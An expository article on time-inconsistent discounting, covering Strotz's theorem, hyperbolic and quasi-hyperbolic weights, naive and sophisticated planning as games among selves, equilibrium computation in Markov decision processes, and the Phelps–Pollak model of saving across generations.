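# Time-inconsistent discounting in long-lived agents and successive generations

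## Why plans change when discounting is not exponential

Discounting a future benefit means giving it less weight because it comes later. People do this with money and chores, economists include it in models of saving, and computer scientists build it into software agents that learn to collect reward over many steps. An agent is time-consistent if the plan that is best today will still be best when its later steps fall due, provided the agent learns nothing new. Under most ways of discounting, an agent can lack this property and later want to abandon the plan it chose. A similar conflict can divide generations. People alive now may want their children to save for their grandchildren, while the children, once they have the money, would rather spend it.

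Several economists had touched on the problem of changing plans before Strotz (1955) analyzed it formally in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He showed that if an agent weights benefits by how far off they are, only exponential weighting avoids this problem.

### Three discount functions

The standard model of choice over time goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928 and Paul Samuelson in 1937. An agent in this model assigns each period a utility, a number for how well things go in it. The agent then multiplies each utility by a weight and adds up the results. The discount function sets these weights, and by convention the present has weight 1.

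Under exponential discounting, the weight on a benefit falls by the same proportion with each period of delay, so a benefit t periods away has weight δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention one rationale, which is that an agent will weight rewards this way if it runs the same risk of dying, 1 − δ, at every step and cares about nothing after its death.

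Under hyperbolic discounting, a benefit t periods away has weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. The weight falls steeply at first and gently later. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) point out in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that with k = 1, waiting one period halves the value of an immediate benefit but takes only an eleventh off the value of a benefit already nine periods away. Psychologists derived curves of this shape from experiments on animals and later applied them to people.

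Quasi-hyperbolic discounting uses the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β below 1. Everything after the present is discounted once by the extra factor β, and from then on the weight falls by the constant factor δ each period. Laibson named and popularized the form in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). It caught on because it keeps the steep first drop of the hyperbola and is much easier to calculate with. Much of the economic literature on "hyperbolic discounting" uses this form, although it is not a special case of the hyperbola.

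| Delay in days | Exponential (δ = 0.95) | Hyperbolic (k = 0.2) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.6, δ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.833 | 0.594 |
| 2 | 0.903 | 0.714 | 0.588 |
| 5 | 0.774 | 0.500 | 0.571 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.333 | 0.543 |
| 30 | 0.215 | 0.143 | 0.444 |
| 31 | 0.204 | 0.139 | 0.439 |

For plans, the ratios between weights matter more than the weights themselves. Going from day 0 to day 1 multiplies the exponential weight by 0.95, and so does going from day 30 to day 31. The same two steps multiply the hyperbolic weight by 0.83 and 0.97, and the quasi-hyperbolic weight by 0.59 and 0.99.

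### A reversal in numbers

Lattimore and Hutter report that many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but on day 30 would rather take 100 dollars immediately than 110 the next day. An agent that discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.2 per day shows the same pattern. Today the weight on day 30 is 1/(1 + 0.2 × 30), or 1/7, so the 100 dollars is worth 14.3. The weight on day 31 is 1/7.2, so the 110 dollars is worth 15.3, and the agent plans to wait for it. On day 30 the 100 dollars has weight 1 and is worth 100, while the 110 dollars is still a day away and is worth 110/1.2 = 91.7, so the agent takes the 100 dollars instead of waiting as planned.

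The hyperbolic agent changes its mind five days before the earlier payment. At that point the two sums are worth exactly 50 dollars each (100/2 and 110/2.2), and from then on the agent prefers the smaller one. The quasi-hyperbolic agent in the table switches later, on day 30 itself. A day earlier, both payments are still in the future, so the penalty β applies to both, and waiting for the larger one reduces its value by only 1 percent. On day 30 the penalty no longer applies to the 100 dollars but still applies to the 110 dollars, which are then worth 65.3. The exponential agent always prefers the 110 dollars. At any distance it compares 100 with 110 × 0.95 = 104.5, because bringing both payments closer multiplies both values by the same number.

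Money is a slightly misleading example because the theory concerns utility. Someone who can borrow and lend freely at 5 percent should be equally content with 100 pounds now or 105 in a year, however impatient they are, because they can exchange one for the other. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, credit Ramsey with first stating this point clearly. A well-known example by the economist Richard Thaler uses apples instead: most people would take one apple today over two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day over one in a year. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) cautions that the same choices would make sense for a person whose enjoyment of apples differs from date to date, with no reversal of preference.

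### Delay and calendar date

That caution rests on a distinction that Strotz illustrated with the example of drinking champagne next September 26. He might give it a certain weight because the day is a certain time away, or because it is his birthday. A weight based on the time remaining will change, and probably grow, as the day approaches, while a weight based on the birthday will be the same in August as in June.

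Both reasons have a place in his formula. Judged from date τ, a consumption plan C has the value

∫ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) dt,

which is a sum over all dates t. The function u gives the utility of consuming C(t) on date t, and birthdays enter here. The discount function λ depends only on the delay, t − τ. As the calendar advances, τ grows and the whole schedule of weights slides forward with it. This is delay-based discounting. In date-anchored discounting the agent settles the weight of each calendar date as seen from one chosen moment and leaves those weights alone afterwards. So long as a theory treats today as fixed, the two are indistinguishable, which is why, in Strotz's view, earlier writers commonly overlooked the difference.

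### Why only a constant rate is consistent

Strotz proved his result for a person with a fixed stock of some good to use up between date 0 and date T, with no interest and no uncertainty. Write m(t) for the marginal utility of consumption on date t, meaning the gain from one more small unit on that date. Seen from date 0, the best plan satisfies

λ(t) · m(t) = constant, for every date t.

If the product were higher in May than in March, moving a unit from March to May would raise the total, so the plan could not have been the best one.

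A product stays constant only if one factor grows at the proportional rate at which the other shrinks. Along the best plan, then, marginal utility on date t rises at the rate at which the discount function is falling at delay t. With a dot for the rate of change,

ṁ(t)/m(t) = −λ̇(t)/λ(t).

Now let the person reconsider on a later date τ, with whatever stock is left. The problem has the same form as before, except that date t is now only t − τ away. The best plan from here on satisfies

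ṁ(t)/m(t) = −λ̇(t − τ)/λ(t − τ).

Suppose the original plan is still the best. Consumption on each remaining date is then unchanged, so m(t) is too, and the left-hand sides of the two equations are equal. The right-hand sides must then be equal, so the discount function falls at the same proportional rate at delay t as at delay t − τ. Since this must hold for every t and τ, the proportional rate is the same at all delays. A weight that starts at 1 and falls at a constant proportional rate is δ^t, which is exponential discounting.

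Conversely, if λ(t) = δ^t, then λ(t − τ) = δ^(−τ) · λ(t), so moving the decision date from 0 to τ multiplies the value of every plan by the same positive number and leaves their ranking unchanged. This argument does not depend on the fixed stock. Strotz used it to extend the result to utilities that depend on past or future consumption and to constraints of any complexity, provided that the decision date enters the problem only through the weights.

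Suppose utility is the logarithm of consumption. Marginal utility is then 1 divided by consumption, so the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the discount weights. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 gives three successive days the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so with 110 units it plans to use 60, then 30, then 20. The next day it has 50 units and two days left, with weights 1 and 1/2, and the best division is now 33.3 and 16.7 instead of the planned 30 and 20. An exponential agent with δ = 1/2 and 70 units plans to use 40, then 20, then 10. The next day it divides the remaining 30 units into 20 and 10, as planned.

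Laibson compares just two ratios to show why plans change under quasi-hyperbolic weights. This year, an agent discounts the year after next by δ relative to next year. When next year comes, the same agent discounts the following year by βδ relative to the current year.

Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, restate the theorem in terms of two independent conditions. Let D(s, t) be the weight that an agent at date s gives to date t. The weights are multiplicative if D(s, t) = D(s, u) · D(u, t) for every date u in between. Discounting from Friday to Wednesday and then from Wednesday to Monday then gives the same result as discounting directly from Friday to Monday. The weights depend on delay alone if D(s, t) = D(s + h, t + h) for every shift h. Together, the conditions require the weight at delay a + b to equal the weight at a times the weight at b, and among reasonably smooth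 functions only exponentials do that. An agent whose weights are multiplicative but also depend on the date can still plan consistently, although its best action then depends on the date as well as its situation. Without multiplicativity, an agent can no longer compute a best plan in the usual way, by working backwards from the value of whatever remains to be done.

### What does not cause inconsistency

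Economists have often read Strotz's theorem as saying that a time-consistent agent must have a constant discount rate. That overstates it, as Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, argues at length, because the theorem covers only weights that depend on delay. The general condition is looser. In the version that Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, gives, plans made on different dates coincide exactly when each calendar date has some fixed weight of its own, and the agent discounts by dividing the weight of the future date by the weight of today's. The ratio between any two future dates then never changes, whatever shape the weights have. (Lattimore and Hutter's general theorem, which a later section takes up, covers agents whose discount function changes with age.)

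So a discount rate that varies by calendar date does no harm. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, imagines planning in 2008 for his eight-year-old daughter. He discounts her consumption at 10 percent a year until 2015 and at 5 percent from 2015 to 2025, because he expects her impatience to change as she grows up. In 2014 he will still be content to apply 5 percent between 2015 and 2016. He would run into trouble only if he applied 10 percent to the next seven years from whatever year it happened to be. (Rasmusen calls every date-anchored scheme "exponential", even one with a varying rate. The more common usage keeps the word for a constant rate.)

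An agent with hyperbolic weights can still plan consistently if it fixes those weights at the starting date and keeps them. Moghimi and colleagues build learning agents that do this, and the agents' best plans are time-consistent as long as they may act differently in the same situation on different dates. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent is also consistent if it counts all rewards equally up to a fixed final step and none after it. But they show that an agent that always counts only the current step and the next one can do as badly as possible. In their example, the agent can collect a reward at any step, and the reward grows slowly the longer it waits. At each step it prefers to wait and collect at the next one, so it waits forever and collects nothing.

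An exponential agent can be very impatient, perhaps unwisely so, and still keep to its plans. With δ = 0.5 per day, it gives almost no weight to next week. Offered 100 dollars or 110 dollars a day later, it values the larger sum at 55 dollars when the smaller is due, and it prefers the smaller sum however far away the two payments are. A quasi-hyperbolic agent can be less patient than an exponential one over short delays and more patient over long ones. Rasmusen compares exponential weights with δ = 0.92 per year against quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.96. The exponential weight is higher at three years, 0.78 against 0.71, but far lower at thirty years, 0.08 against 0.24.

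Inconsistency can also come from too much patience. A person is present-biased if they give the current period more weight relative to the next than they give a later period relative to the one after it, and future-biased if they give it less. Someone who always cares little about the current year and a great deal about later ones will plan in 2010 to spend lavishly in 2015, then put off the spending again when 2015 arrives.

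### Consistency and looking the same from every date

By the usual definition, a change of plan is inconsistent only if the person has learned nothing new. A runner who cancels Thursday's run because of a twisted ankle has not been inconsistent if on Monday she would have agreed to cancel in that event. Ericson and Laibson therefore define consistency by comparing what a person wants beforehand for each possible state of affairs with what she wants at the time.

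A second assumption is harder to spot, and Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, brought it into the open by separating three properties of an agent's preferences over dated payments:

- Stationarity: judged from a single date, the ranking of two payments stays the same when both move further off by the same amount.
- Time invariance: preferences look the same from every date, so the agent ranks "now or in a week" next month as it does today.
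- Time consistency: the ranking of two payments on fixed calendar dates is the same whichever date the agent judges from.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose that today you are indifferent between 100 dollars in four weeks and 104 dollars in five. If your preferences are stationary, you are also indifferent today between 100 dollars now and 104 dollars in a week. If they are also time-invariant, then four weeks from today you will be indifferent between 100 dollars immediately and 104 dollars a week later. These are the same two payments you compared at the start, and you still judge them the same way, so your preferences are time-consistent.

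Discounting that depends only on delay is time-invariant, so any departure from a constant rate makes it inconsistent. For example, a hyperbolic agent that uses the same curve every day is time-invariant but not stationary, so it cannot be consistent. An agent that anchors the same curve to a fixed date is not time-invariant, but it stays consistent. A third agent discounts exponentially each day, but at a rate that drifts from one day to the next. Its preferences are stationary on any given day, but it keeps abandoning its plans because the rate changes.

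Halevy tested how often these patterns occur among first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. Each student chose between 100 dollars immediately and varying amounts a week later, and between 100 dollars in four weeks and varying amounts in five. Four weeks later, the students chose again between immediate payment and payment after a week. Taking their answers at face value, 56 of the 117 students were time-consistent, and 15 of those had non-stationary preferences. Another 25 had stationary preferences but were inconsistent because their preferences had changed between the two sessions. Twelve students fit the textbook hyperbolic model, with preferences that were time-invariant but not stationary, and only 3 of them leaned towards the present. A second experiment with 59 students gave similar proportions.

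The payments were in money, and lack of cash probably explains some of the shifting, since only 4 of the 25 students who took every immediate payment in at least one session gave time-invariant answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people discount utility. It is much stronger evidence against the common shortcut of asking people on one day about near and distant payments and inferring from a reversal that they will later break their plans.

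In *Time consistency and stationarity*, Schwarz describes someone who likes wine now and then. This person may want a glass today but none in ten days, knowing that they will have had some the evening before. These preferences are not stationary, but the person will still not want wine when the tenth day comes. Schwarz concludes that ranking single payments means assuming that a good's value on one day doesn't depend on what comes before or after, although Halevy says he needs no such assumption. The objection doesn't affect the logic of the three properties for isolated payments, but it limits how much of ordinary life they describe.

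### Selves and generations

When an agent applies the same non-exponential discount weights from each new present, its ranking of plans can change over time, and it is no longer obvious which plan is the agent's own. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and compared them to a family of brothers. The eldest divides the yearly income of an estate among them all until he dies, and then the next brother takes over with his own favourites. Laibson later modelled a consumer with T periods to live as T players in a game, each of whom controls one period's consumption and has its own ranking of outcomes. A naive agent wrongly expects its later selves to carry out its present plan. A sophisticated agent foresees what they will choose, and may plan around them or resort to precommitment, which means removing or penalising some of their options.

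The players can also be different people. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the quasi-hyperbolic weights in 1968 for a society deciding how much to save. As Ericson and Laibson explain, their model differs from the later models of one person only in that each period's utility belongs to a new generation. Parents discount their grandchildren's utility relative to their children's by δ, but the children later discount the grandchildren's utility relative to their own by βδ. Children who depart from their parents' plan have not changed their minds, because they did not make the plan.

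## The view that each self should plan around its successors

An agent may know that its later selves will rank plans differently and have no way to bind them. Strotz thought such an agent should accept the conflict and treat its successors' disobedience as a constraint, like its budget, that rules out any plan they would drop. The agent would then choose "the best plan among those that he will actually follow", an approach Strotz called consistent planning.

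The case is strongest where the successors are plainly other people. Ekeland and Lazrak (2006), in *Being serious about non-commitment*, consider successive governments that agree on how to measure the public's utility in any given year but can disagree about the best policy, because each discounts from its own time in office. A government considering a long programme that its successors will abandon should judge it by the first few years of the programme and whatever the successors do next. The same argument applies when the later decision-makers are one person at later dates, because the present self's view of what they ought to do doesn't change what they will do.

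### The agent that never collects

A naive agent ignores this advice and can end up with nothing as a result. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of an agent that counts only the current step and the next one. It can collect a reward only once, and the reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. The agent always waits for the larger reward at the next step, so it never collects anything, although any of its selves could have taken at least 1/2.

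Each self in this story wrongly expects the next self to collect. An exponential agent with the same expectation is right. With δ = 0.9, the agent at step 1 values the first four rewards at 0.500, 0.600, 0.608 and 0.583, so it plans to collect at step 3 and does.

Naivety can do much less harm than this. Lattimore and Hutter prove a bound on what the first self can lose through later changes of plan, and the bound is small if successive selves weight the future in nearly the same way. Rounding errors in an exponential agent's weights, for example, do little harm. Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead and so discount in the same way as the agent that never collects. They rarely have this problem, presumably because few games reward endless delay.

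Tyson quotes a more general complaint about naive behaviour from a 1973 paper by Blackorby and colleagues, that in retrospect it "makes no sense from any point of view". At each moment the agent starts on the plan that looks best, then drops it for another. Its history is made up of the first steps of many plans, and there may be no self who would have chosen that whole history.

### A game with one player per date

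Lattimore and Hutter, like Laibson, treat the selves of a sophisticated agent as players in a game and look for a subgame perfect equilibrium. This is a plan in which, at any point the game could reach, no self would gain by changing its own action while the others keep to theirs.

In their numerical example, the first self can take a safe reward of 4 at once, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, the second self chooses between a quick reward of 3 and a reward of 1 followed by 3 a step later. The first self gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, while the second self gives the last two steps weights of 3 and 1.

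| Path | Rewards | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe reward | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Continue, then take the quick reward | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first self would most like to continue and then wait, which is worth 9 to it. But the second self decides whether to wait, and it prefers the quick reward, which it values at 9, to waiting, which it values at 6. The first self can therefore get 8 by stopping or 5 by continuing, so it should stop. A naive agent would continue because it expects to get 9, but it would get only 5.

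This example also shows a drawback of the view, which is that planning around a successor can leave both selves with an outcome they like less than one they could have reached together. Both would rather continue and wait than take the safe reward, the first by 9 to 8 and the second by 6 to 0, but the first self takes the safe reward. Ekeland and Lazrak compare equilibrium plans in general to the prisoner's dilemma for this reason. We can still think the first self chose correctly, because it had no way to make the second self wait.

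A sophisticated agent's choices can also depend on options that it never takes. Suppose the quick reward falls from 3 to 1. The second self now prefers to wait, by 6 to 3, so the first self continues and gets its 9. The first self has switched from the safe reward to a path that was already available, because an option that neither self uses has become worse. No fixed set of discount weights could produce both choices, since the safe reward would have to rank above the waiting path in one case and below it in the other. Lattimore and Hutter use this pair of cases to prove that consistent planning is not ordinary maximisation with different weights.

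In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) use this dependence to infer what an agent expects of itself from how it ranks menus, the sets of options from which its later self will choose. If the agent strictly prefers a menu with some options removed, it must expect its later self to pick one of the removed options. If it is indifferent to losing options that its later self would not in fact have chosen, its expectations are correct and it is sophisticated.

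### Strotz's error and Pollak's correction

Strotz tried to work out what consistent planning implies for his own problem, in which a person uses up a fixed stock by date T, and he got it wrong. He let the self at each date commit itself for a very short interval. He took as given the amount it would consume during the interval, and he took all later consumption as given too. The self then has nothing to decide except how to spread a fixed amount over a few moments, and for that purpose only the beginning of the discount function matters. As the interval shrinks to nothing, the condition becomes

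ṁ(t)/m(t) = −λ̇(0)/λ(0), for every date t,

where m is again marginal utility and λ the discount function. The right-hand side is now a constant, so this is how an exponential discounter behaves. Strotz concluded that a person who cannot precommit should replace his true discount function with the exponential function that has the same slope at delay zero. He suspected that parents and social pressure teach most of us to do roughly this.

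Oddly, the advice can require someone who cares a good deal about next month to act as if he hardly cared about it. For hyperbolic weights with k = 0.2 per day, the matching exponential falls by 18 percent a day. At a delay of 30 days, it gives a weight of 0.002, while the true function gives 0.143.

Strotz's mistake was to hold later selves' consumption fixed. If a self consumes less today, its successors inherit more, and they will consume the extra as they see fit. To decide how much to leave them, it therefore has to value everything they will do with the stock, however far off. Suppose utility is logarithmic and the stock has to last 30 days. Under Strotz's rule, the hyperbolic agent starts by consuming at a rate of 20 percent of the stock per day. The correct starting rate is 10.3 percent, which is 1 divided by the area under the discount function over the 30 days.

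According to Tyson, Robert Pollak showed in a 1968 paper that Strotz's treatment was defective, and the terms "naive" and "sophisticated" apparently come from that paper. The economist Encarnacion adds that Strotz seems to have accepted the criticism. Strotz had mentioned in a footnote the version of the problem that later economists adopted, where each self chooses consumption only for its own period, but he set it aside as more complex and apparently less fruitful.

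Pollak's method works backwards from the last date. The last self consumes whatever is left. The self before it knows this, so it can work out the best division of any stock it might inherit, and so on back to the first self. Take the earlier example of an agent with logarithmic utility, 110 units, and weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on three successive days. The second self will consume two thirds of what it inherits and leave one third. If the first self consumes c, its value is therefore

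ln c + ½ ln(⅔(110 − c)) + ⅓ ln(⅓(110 − c)).

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the fractions ⅔ and ⅓ only add constants. Apart from these constants, the value is ln c + ⅚ ln(110 − c), which is highest at c = 60.

### When foresight makes no difference

The naive agent also consumed 60 units on the first day. Both agents then consumed 33.3 units and 16.7 units, and they differed only in that the sophisticated one predicted this. Pollak proved that with logarithmic utility, naive and sophisticated agents save the same fraction of their wealth as each other in every period, whatever their discount function.

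Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, extend the result to utility of the form c^(1−θ)/(1−θ). The number θ measures how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises, and θ = 1 stands for the logarithm. If the agent gives the coming periods weights w₁, w₂ and so on, a naive agent consumes the fraction

1 / (1 + w₁^(1/θ) + w₂^(1/θ) + …)

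of its wealth. The sophisticated agent consumes the same fraction if θ = 1, a smaller one if θ is above 1, and a larger one if θ is below 1. (In the last two periods the two agents always agree, because there is no conflict left to foresee.) The discount function affects the size of the gap but not its direction.

This is surprising because we might expect a present-biased agent to save more once it understands its bias, and a future-biased agent to save less. Groneck and colleagues point out that when we reason this way, we assume a sophisticated self is responding to naive successors, when its successors are sophisticated too.

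The direction of the gap is easier to understand if we think of saving as having a return. Whichever way the successors are biased, they will divide the stock in a way the present self thinks is wrong, so a unit left to them does less good by the present self's standards than a naive agent supposes. This in effect lowers the return on saving, which makes saving less worthwhile but also means the agent has to save more to provide decently for later periods. The first effect is larger when θ is below 1, the second is larger when θ is above 1, and they cancel with logarithmic utility.

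The gap between naive and sophisticated agents can be small. With three periods, β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the naive agent consumes 66.7 percent of its stock in the first period if θ = 0.5, and the sophisticated agent consumes 69.0 percent. If θ = 2, the figures are 41.4 and 41.1 percent. Groneck and colleagues find that the difference can be large over longer lives at plausible values of θ. In this model, governments can raise saving by teaching people about their own inconsistency only if θ is above 1.

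The result holds when returns on wealth are risky, but it fails when labour income is risky or the agent cannot borrow freely. When it fails, the fraction of wealth that a self consumes depends on how rich it is, so a sophisticated self can influence its successor's behaviour by leaving it more or less wealth. A naive agent doesn't recognise this influence.

*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) describes two further families of preferences for which naive and sophisticated plans coincide. In these cases, an agent whose preferences never change would choose the same path. Likewise, in the 110-unit example, an agent with date-anchored weights of 1, 0.56 and 0.28 would also consume 60, 33.3 and 16.7 units, so an observer who saw only the consumption could not tell that the hyperbolic agent's preferences had changed.

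### Does a consistent plan always exist?

Pollak's method always yields a plan if there is a last date, each self has finitely many options, and there is a rule for breaking ties. Saving problems are harder because a self can usually consume any amount up to what it has. In 1973 Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari treated each period as a separate player and looked for equilibria of the resulting game. They also gave an example of how consistent planning can fail when there are infinitely many options, and Gul and Pesendorfer build on this example.

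Ekeland and Lazrak judge that games in which each self plans around its successors typically have no subgame perfect equilibrium. The amount one self leaves limits what the next can do, and the next self's response to that amount may jump. Suppose the successor starts to spend much more freely once its inheritance reaches 50 units. The present self may want to leave as much as it can while staying below 50, but there is no largest amount below 50, so it has no best choice. Groneck and colleagues avoid this problem because each self in their basic model consumes a fixed fraction of its wealth, however much it inherits, so its consumption never jumps.

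Gul and Pesendorfer consider an agent that can always find two nearly identical consumption paths such that it would like to commit to one but will end up choosing the other. They show that if consumption can take any value and there are more than three periods, no quasi-hyperbolic agent of this kind can have well-defined preferences over every possible decision problem. Particular saving problems may still have solutions.

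Ekeland and Lazrak instead let time run continuously, as Strotz did. In their model, too, each self can commit itself and its immediate successors for a vanishingly short interval. Unlike Strotz, they hold fixed the later selves' strategy, which is the rule for how much each self consumes given the capital it finds. If the present self saves a little more, later consumption adjusts. A strategy is an equilibrium if no self can gain by departing from it during its brief interval. The naive strategy is an equilibrium only when utility is logarithmic, which fits Pollak's result. For the general case, they could show only that equilibria exist close to the final date. Lattimore and Hutter count Peleg and Yaari's paper and a 1980 paper by Steven Goldman among the partial positive results for continuous time.

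Lattimore and Hutter's own theorem is more reassuring. It covers agents that act in separate steps and may live forever, in an environment that may be random, with any discount weights at each age. A subgame perfect equilibrium always exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and rewards in the very distant future add almost nothing to the total. To prove this, they cut the problem off after a finite number of steps, so that working backwards is sure to succeed, and then move the cut-off further and further away. Some sequence of the resulting plans converges to an equilibrium of the problem with no cut-off. The proof relies heavily on the finite set of actions, which excludes savers who can choose any amount.

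### Which consistent plan?

There may be several consistent plans, and the theory does not determine which one the selves should follow. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with a sophisticated version of the agent that never collects. A self that expects the next one to collect should wait, because the next reward is larger and falls within the two steps it cares about. A self that expects the next one to wait should collect now, since otherwise it gets nothing it values. The selves must therefore alternate between collecting and waiting, which leaves exactly two consistent plans. If the selves at odd steps collect, the agent takes 1/2 at step 1. If those at even steps collect, it takes 2/3 at step 2.

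Either equilibrium is much better than waiting forever. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can choose between them because it moves first, and that it should wait and let the second self take the 2/3. But the second self can reason in the same way. It would prefer the equilibrium in which the selves at odd steps collect, because then it could wait and see 3/4 collected at step 3. If every self claims the right to choose the equilibrium, none of them collects, and the agent waits forever. The selves need a shared expectation about who will collect, and their preferences don't give them one.

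In *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, Asheim (1997) argues that subgame perfection is too weak for this reason and that consistent planning requires a stricter standard. He links this standard to the question of when a group will stick to an agreement that its members are free to renegotiate. Lattimore and Hutter instead see the lack of a unique plan as another reason to give an agent consistent discount weights in the first place.

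Consistent planning also requires the agent to know exactly how each of its later selves will weight the future, and each later self to know the same about those that follow it. Tyson complains that economists came to assume that ordinary savers have this knowledge mainly because others had described doing so as standard practice. That is a fair point about people, but it does not count against the advice, because an agent that knows only roughly what its successors will do should still plan around its best guess.

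### What algorithms can compute

Computer scientists usually study such agents in Markov decision processes. In these models an agent moves between states, and its action in each state determines its reward and the probabilities of its next state. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines naive, sophisticated and resolute agents in this setting. Resolute agents keep to their first plan even if their preferences later change. Under exponential discounting all three types behave optimally, so the distinction matters only for other discount functions.

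Equilibria are much harder to compute than ordinary best plans. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023), Gan, Hennes and colleagues studied an agent that discounts exponentially at every age, but at a rate that changes as it gets older. If the rate approaches a limit, then except for some special values of that limit, all selves after a certain date want the same thing, and an algorithm can work backwards from that date. But deciding whether any equilibrium starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With a constant rate, an algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time. Gan and colleagues also gave an algorithm for approximate equilibria, in which no self could gain more than a small amount by deviating.

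Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, allow much more general discounting and infinitely many states. They use policy iteration, in which they guess how the later selves will behave, compute the present self's best response, use that response as the next guess, and repeat. A small bonus for acting randomly smooths the responses. If discounting is strong enough, the guesses converge exponentially fast to a plan that is close to an equilibrium of the problem without the bonus.

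Cao and Wang show that the method can fail when discounting is weak. In their example, an agent stuck in a bad state takes a penalty of 2 at each step. It can accept an extra penalty of up to 4 for a chance of escape, and the full 4 makes escape certain. If later selves will hardly try to escape, staying carries a discounted penalty of about 51, so the present self should accept the extra 4 and escape. If later selves will escape at once, staying carries a penalty of only about 3, so the present self should leave the escape to them. The method alternates between these two answers forever. In the only equilibrium, the penalty for staying is almost exactly 4 and each self escapes about half the time.

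As in the game of the growing reward, each self wants to act only if the next one won't. The selves could take turns in that game, but this algorithm looks for a single rule for every date, and under such a rule they have to randomise. Cao and Wang note that equilibria without randomisation can fail to exist even with finitely many states. This does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, which allows a plan to depend on the whole history.

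The failure also depends on an infinite horizon. In *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026), Cao and Wang report that the same kind of algorithm converges to the unique equilibrium in continuous time with a finite horizon. Most learning methods for hyperbolic agents, such as the one in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), compute the plan that the first self likes best rather than an equilibrium. That plan is useful to the first self only if something makes the later selves follow it.

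## The Phelps–Pollak model of saving across generations

The founder of a family fortune cannot make later generations follow a plan, because once the founder dies, the heirs decide how much to pass on. Frank Ramsey had noticed this difficulty by 1928, in a passage that Barro quotes in *Ramsey Meets Laibson in the Neoclassical Growth Model*. Suppose people discount the next fifty years at a high rate and everything later at a lower one. People in 1928 would then compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but people in 2000 would compare them at the higher one. Ramsey kept the rate constant so that successive generations would share one system of preferences.

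Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, let the generations disagree and worked out how much each would save.

### Perfect and imperfect altruism

In Phelps and Pollak's model, each generation replaces the last without overlap. It inherits wealth, consumes part of it and saves the rest, and every unit saved becomes R units for the next generation. A generation chooses only its own saving. It applies the quasi-hyperbolic weights with delay counted in generations, giving a weight of 1 to its own utility and weights of βδ, βδ² and so on to the utilities of the generations that follow.

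Phelps and Pollak call altruism perfect when β = 1, meaning that a generation weighs its own consumption against its children's just as it weighs any later generation's consumption against that of the generation after it. *Perfect and total altruism across the generations* (Fels and Zeckhauser, 2008) quotes their definition in full. When β is below 1, altruism is imperfect, and a generation gives its own consumption extra weight.

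Altruism can be perfect in this sense without being generous. With β = 1 and δ = 0.5, parents give their children half the weight they give themselves, and their grandchildren a quarter, yet their altruism is perfect. With β = 0.9 and δ = 0.99, the weights are 0.89 and 0.88, which is far more generous, but the altruism is imperfect. Successive generations will agree on a saving plan in the first case but not in the second.

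The obvious explanation for a β below 1 is selfishness, but Fels and Zeckhauser found another. Suppose parents care about their descendants' total welfare, including the satisfaction those descendants take in the welfare of their own children. Suppose also that they give weight 0.45 to their children's total welfare, 0.45² to their grandchildren's, 0.45³ to the next generation's, and so on. A grandchild's consumption then counts twice, once directly (0.2025) and once because the child cares about it (0.45 × 0.45, also 0.2025), for a total of 0.405. The same calculation gives great-grandchildren's consumption a weight of 0.3645. The resulting weights on consumption, 0.45, 0.405, 0.3645 and so on, are exactly the Phelps–Pollak weights with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9.

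Fels and Zeckhauser conclude that perfect altruism is incompatible with caring about total welfare. This is true if, as they assume, parents care directly about every later generation. If parents instead care directly only about their own children's total welfare, and about their grandchildren only through it, the weights on consumption are exponential and altruism is perfect. Barro mentions such preferences as a way to avoid inconsistency.

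The model's assumption that generations do not overlap also matters. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2014) show in *Second-best national saving and growth with intergenerational disagreement* that when generations do overlap, a government that adds up the welfare of everyone alive may even be biased towards the future.

### What each generation saves

Take logarithmic utility, and suppose for the moment that every later generation will save some fixed share of whatever it inherits. The present generation does not need to know what the share is. If it leaves 1 percent more, its children will have 1 percent more wealth, consume 1 percent more and leave 1 percent more, and so will everyone after them. A generation that saves the share s of its wealth therefore gets the value

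ln(1 − s) + (βδ + βδ² + βδ³ + …) · ln s,

plus terms that it cannot affect. The sum in brackets is βδ/(1 − δ), and the value is highest at

s = βδ / (1 − δ + βδ).

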